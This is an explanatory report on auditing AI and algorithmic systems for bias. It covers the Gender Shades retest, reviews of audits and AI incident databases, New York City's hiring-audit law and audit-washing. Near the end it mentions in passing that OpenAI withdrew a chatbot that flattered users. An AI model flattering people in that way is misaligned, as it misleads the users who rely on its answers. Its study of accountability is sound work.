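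Public funding could pay for research on questions that no company wants to ask. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI's wider effects on society. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants for misinformation research, saying it would not support work that could be used to restrict Americans' constitutionally protected speech. Rubio later gave much the same reason for the visa bans.

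Governments could also make the companies pay without letting them choose the investigators. The EU charges the largest online platforms an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee pays for the European Commission's own work, so a campaign group that buys advertisements to test a platform's software still has to raise its own money.

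## What changes after a harm is made public

Outside investigators publicize harms in the hope that someone will repair the system. The closest thing to a controlled test of whether this works is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to *Gender Shades*. The 2018 *Gender Shades* study found that products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same photographs in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which *Gender Shades* had covered.

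| Product | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |

The three named companies had cut their error rates for this group by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had error rates about as high as those of the named companies the year before. If this kind of software had been improving across the industry, their products should have improved too, and Amazon could afford the work as easily as IBM. Naming the companies alongside their competitors probably pushed them to act.

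A comparison of five companies can't prove that being publicly named caused the improvement, though. Nobody had run this test on Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017, so either might have started out worse than IBM's and improved as fast. The researchers also picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*. Even if they had chosen at random, there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so the named companies would have had a one in ten chance of taking the top three places by luck. Some of the improvement may also be specific to these photographs, because the published study described them well enough for a company to build its own copy of the test, as IBM did.

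It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from publicity. Buolamwini and Gebru privately sent the companies their results on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before The New York Times reported them. IBM released a new version 66 days after that warning, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. IBM is unlikely to have done all the work in the two weeks after the article appeared, so the warning, or the prospect of bad press, may have been enough.

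IBM and Microsoft both attributed their improvements largely to better training data, which fits Buolamwini and Gebru's guess about the cause. But IBM's search for more varied faces created a new problem, because the company built its Diversity in Faces collection from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them.

### The dispute with Amazon

When the new study came out in January 2019, Amazon objected that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying the person, that the researchers had not used the latest version of its software, and that Amazon advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%. Dozens of AI researchers signed a letter defending the study.

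IBM's figures show that the point about confidence has some merit. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Both figures could be right. A customer who discards doubtful answers will see fewer mistakes but get no answer for some faces. If most of those faces belong to darker-skinned women, the product still serves them worse.

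Amazon was also right that the two tasks differ. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Identification software therefore had racial biases too, but Amazon had not submitted its product, so the test did not measure how it performed.

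In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. Campaigners had been citing audits of facial recognition for two years by then. But the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and without those protests the audits might not have been enough to change the companies' policies.

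### Which audits led to change

*Gender Shades* is unusual among academic audits in having a follow-up. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audits and describe their effects as often unclear. Many of the audits don't seem to aim for an effect. Among audits of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mention some form of "bias" but only 14% mention "accountability". The review found more visible results among six kinds of auditor outside academia.

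| Kind of auditor | What followed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to systems | Facebook gave up a tool for targeting housing advertisements |
| Campaign groups | Court victories, suspensions, withdrawals | The American Civil Liberties Union won an order against algorithmic welfare cuts for disabled people in Idaho |
| Government bodies | Fines and standards | Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
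| Law firms | Withdrawals and disclosure, mainly through one non-profit firm, Foxglove | Britain abandoned an algorithm that set school-leavers' exam grades |
| Companies commissioning reports on themselves | Some reforms, many promises | Facebook's civil rights audit |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear | ORCAA's work influenced a White House policy document |

Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists had the most impact, but their comparison is unfair to academics. They searched conference proceedings systematically for academic audits, but chose a few well-known organisations to represent everyone else, including only two newsrooms. An average academic paper will look ineffective beside ProPublica's most famous investigation. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and some has led to withdrawals. For example, the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train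 image software, withdrew it after an academic audit found offensive labels.

Birhane and colleagues argue that audits achieve more when auditors name a target and specify what it should do. Critics considered ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which screens job candidates, too general to support any particular demand. HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

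### How companies respond to recorded incidents

Well-known cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. *From Incidents to Insights* covers all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response. The tag is meant for official public statements from the organisation that built or ran the system. The editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents.

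Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that the organisation issued unprompted. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 is consistent with its finding that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the definition.) The others contained comments that companies gave when journalists or regulators asked, or reactions from others, such as parents and lawmakers.

One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the maker of a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In a third, Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. The organisations promised to improve but gave almost no technical detail, so other developers could learn little from them.

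These figures understate what companies do, because a developer may fix a fault without announcing it, and the editors can tag only the statements that reach them, mostly through English-language news. The figures are better evidence that developers seldom explain a failure in public unless someone presses them to.

Law seems to affect how seriously a company responds. The study found seven incidents with a tagged response in which a company had both built and run the system that harmed users. In three of them, authorities had used existing law, such as trading or data protection rules, to make the company respond. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. Who suffered the harm may also matter. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended the public, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Two cases seven years apart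 can't establish a pattern, especially as Microsoft may have changed its policies in between.

The incidents that provoked the widest reaction often had no known developer or deployer. Such cases made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. In 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that fake nude pictures of them had circulated among students. The police could not recover the images. Parents organised meetings, and one 14-year-old and her mother went to Washington to campaign for a law. The people harmed had no company to negotiate with, but they influenced the law. In April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to create or share harmful deepfakes, and a month later a federal law, the Take It Down Act, required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's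 request.

### What people received after a harm

Repairing a product does not help someone who has already lost a job or been wrongly arrested. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked for responses to 1,060 incidents in another public collection, the AIAAIC repository. They read 200 cases to list the possible responses, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for each one in the full set.

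| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement from whoever was responsible | 541 | 51% |
| An investigation | 357 | 34% |
| A lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or a product recall | 121 | 11% |
| A penalty, such as a fine, prosecution or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| A change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| A change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
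| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

This table shows many more public statements than *From Incidents to Insights* found, because Xiao and colleagues counted denials, excuses and comments to reporters.

Compensation was the only response that gave the people harmed money or other material help. The amounts varied widely. DoorDash, a food delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a claim over misleading tipping practices, while a Milan court awarded an entrepreneur €3,800 for damaging phrases that Google's search box suggested alongside his name. Penalties were more common but usually benefited someone other than the people harmed. Facebook's $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users, went to the US Treasury. Users received money only through a separate lawsuit, which Facebook's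 parent company settled for $725 million.

Affected people appear in the study mainly as protesters and plaintiffs. Affected users helped start legal action in 7.9% of the incidents, but the model found no case of them taking part in changing a system's design. The study may miss some of their influence, since a company that redesigns a product after complaints is unlikely to credit the people who complained.

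The exact percentages are uncertain. The language model agreed with human readers on 87% of the responses they checked, but even a low error rate can produce many false positives when an outcome is rare. If the model wrongly found compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases would be false. It may also have missed real payments, and the source articles would not mention confidential settlements. Some cases were still unresolved when the data ended in December 2024. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide is included, but the agreement to settle came in January 2026. Even if the true figure were twice as high, most people in these incidents would have no publicly recorded compensation.

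### New York City's compulsory audits

Most of these responses depended on someone first exposing a problem. New York City tried to make employers check for problems routinely through Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

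The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next round, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which is the threshold in the four-fifths rule used in American hiring cases. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the software and still comply. Publication was meant to make candidates avoid employers with bad results and to embarrass those employers into choosing fairer software.

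For this to work, employers have to publish the audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

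The missing audits don't prove that nearly every employer was breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Others may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit they decided not to publish. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell which of these is the case, and the title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem.

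Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. The student investigators collected 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. This could be because the software is fair, or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

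Missing data can hide a disparity even in a published audit. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 500 applicants did not give their sex, and the employer selected 100 of them. If they were all women, the women's true selection rate would be 550 out of 1,500, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could put many of the audited tools below four-fifths. They also found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved. They recommend a central public register.

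In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. These cases most needed an investigator, because candidates could not complain about software they didn't know the employer was using.

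The department promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 it had a more combative commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect tougher enforcement in general, which may or may not extend to hiring software.

The law led a few employers to stop using the software, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. That may have protected some candidates from a biased tool, but it may also have returned them to biased recruiters, whom nobody has to audit. Too few audits have been published to tell whether hiring in New York became fairer.

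### Audits for the sake of appearances

Some news coverage described Local Law 144 as requiring companies to prove their hiring software was free of bias. An employer could benefit from that impression while publishing an audit that showed bias. This is one form of audit-washing, in which an organisation uses an audit to look accountable without changing what it does. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an inadequate audit can be worse than none, because it can excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

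The paper's main example is Facebook's civil rights audit, which the company commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' 89-page final report, published in 2020, called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", so the audit was not simply audit-washing. But Facebook was free to choose which recommendations to follow, and Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said it would not make every change. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change said the recommendations were only as good as the action Facebook took on them.

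After journalists and researchers investigated Facebook's housing advertisements, the US Justice Department accused Meta (formerly Facebook) of breaking the Fair Housing Act. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to drop the targeting tool and build a system to reduce racial and sex differences in who saw housing advertisements. An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to check that the new system met agreed targets. Meta paid for an outside review in both cases, but it had to act on the findings only in the housing case.

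### When findings lead to change

Cases that end in change tend to share several conditions: investigators name a target, a legal standard already exists, the press takes an interest, and an authority can compel the company to act. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and few cases show the effect of one condition apart from the others.

Raji and Buolamwini's re-test is the best-designed evidence that publicly naming companies leads them to fix harms, although it covered only five companies. Naming isn't always necessary. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name Optum in their paper on its biased health care software, but Optum still worked with them to fix the bias. The bias also made the product worse at finding sick patients, so Optum had a commercial reason to correct it.

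Press attention can bring quick results when a repair is cheap and the fault annoys customers. Twitter changed its image cropping, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot, without an order from anyone. But publicity alone is clearly not enough, since almost every incident in the public collections received some coverage and most led to no recorded repair or compensation. Researchers cannot use these collections to measure how much the press helps, because they contain hardly any unreported incidents for comparison. When X restricted Grok's image-making in January 2026, reporters, campaigners and several governments were all pressing it to act, so nobody can say whose pressure led to the restriction.

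The case for a legal standard rests mostly on contrasts like the one between Facebook's two reviews. It is plausible because a standard lets people settle a dispute about fairness by checking whether the standard was met. Local Law 144 supports it too, since a candidate who finds a poor impact ratio can't call it a violation of that law. But investigators may choose harms that are already illegal, which would make a legal standard look more effective than it is.

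Legal compulsion has the strongest evidence as a cause of change, though some of that evidence is circular. Regulators and other public authorities were involved in 101 of the 114 incidents with penalties in Xiao and colleagues' study, but few others can impose a fine. The settlement over housing advertisements and the court order in Idaho are better evidence, because in both cases a public authority or court changed what the system did to people. New York's experience shows that authorities also have to use their powers.

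Global Witness's complaints about Facebook's job advertisements led the Dutch and French equality bodies to find discrimination, but neither body can impose a fine or order Meta to change its software. Global Witness had named the company, sex discrimination was already illegal, and the press covered the results. To force a change, the complainants would still have to persuade a court or a regulator with stronger powers.
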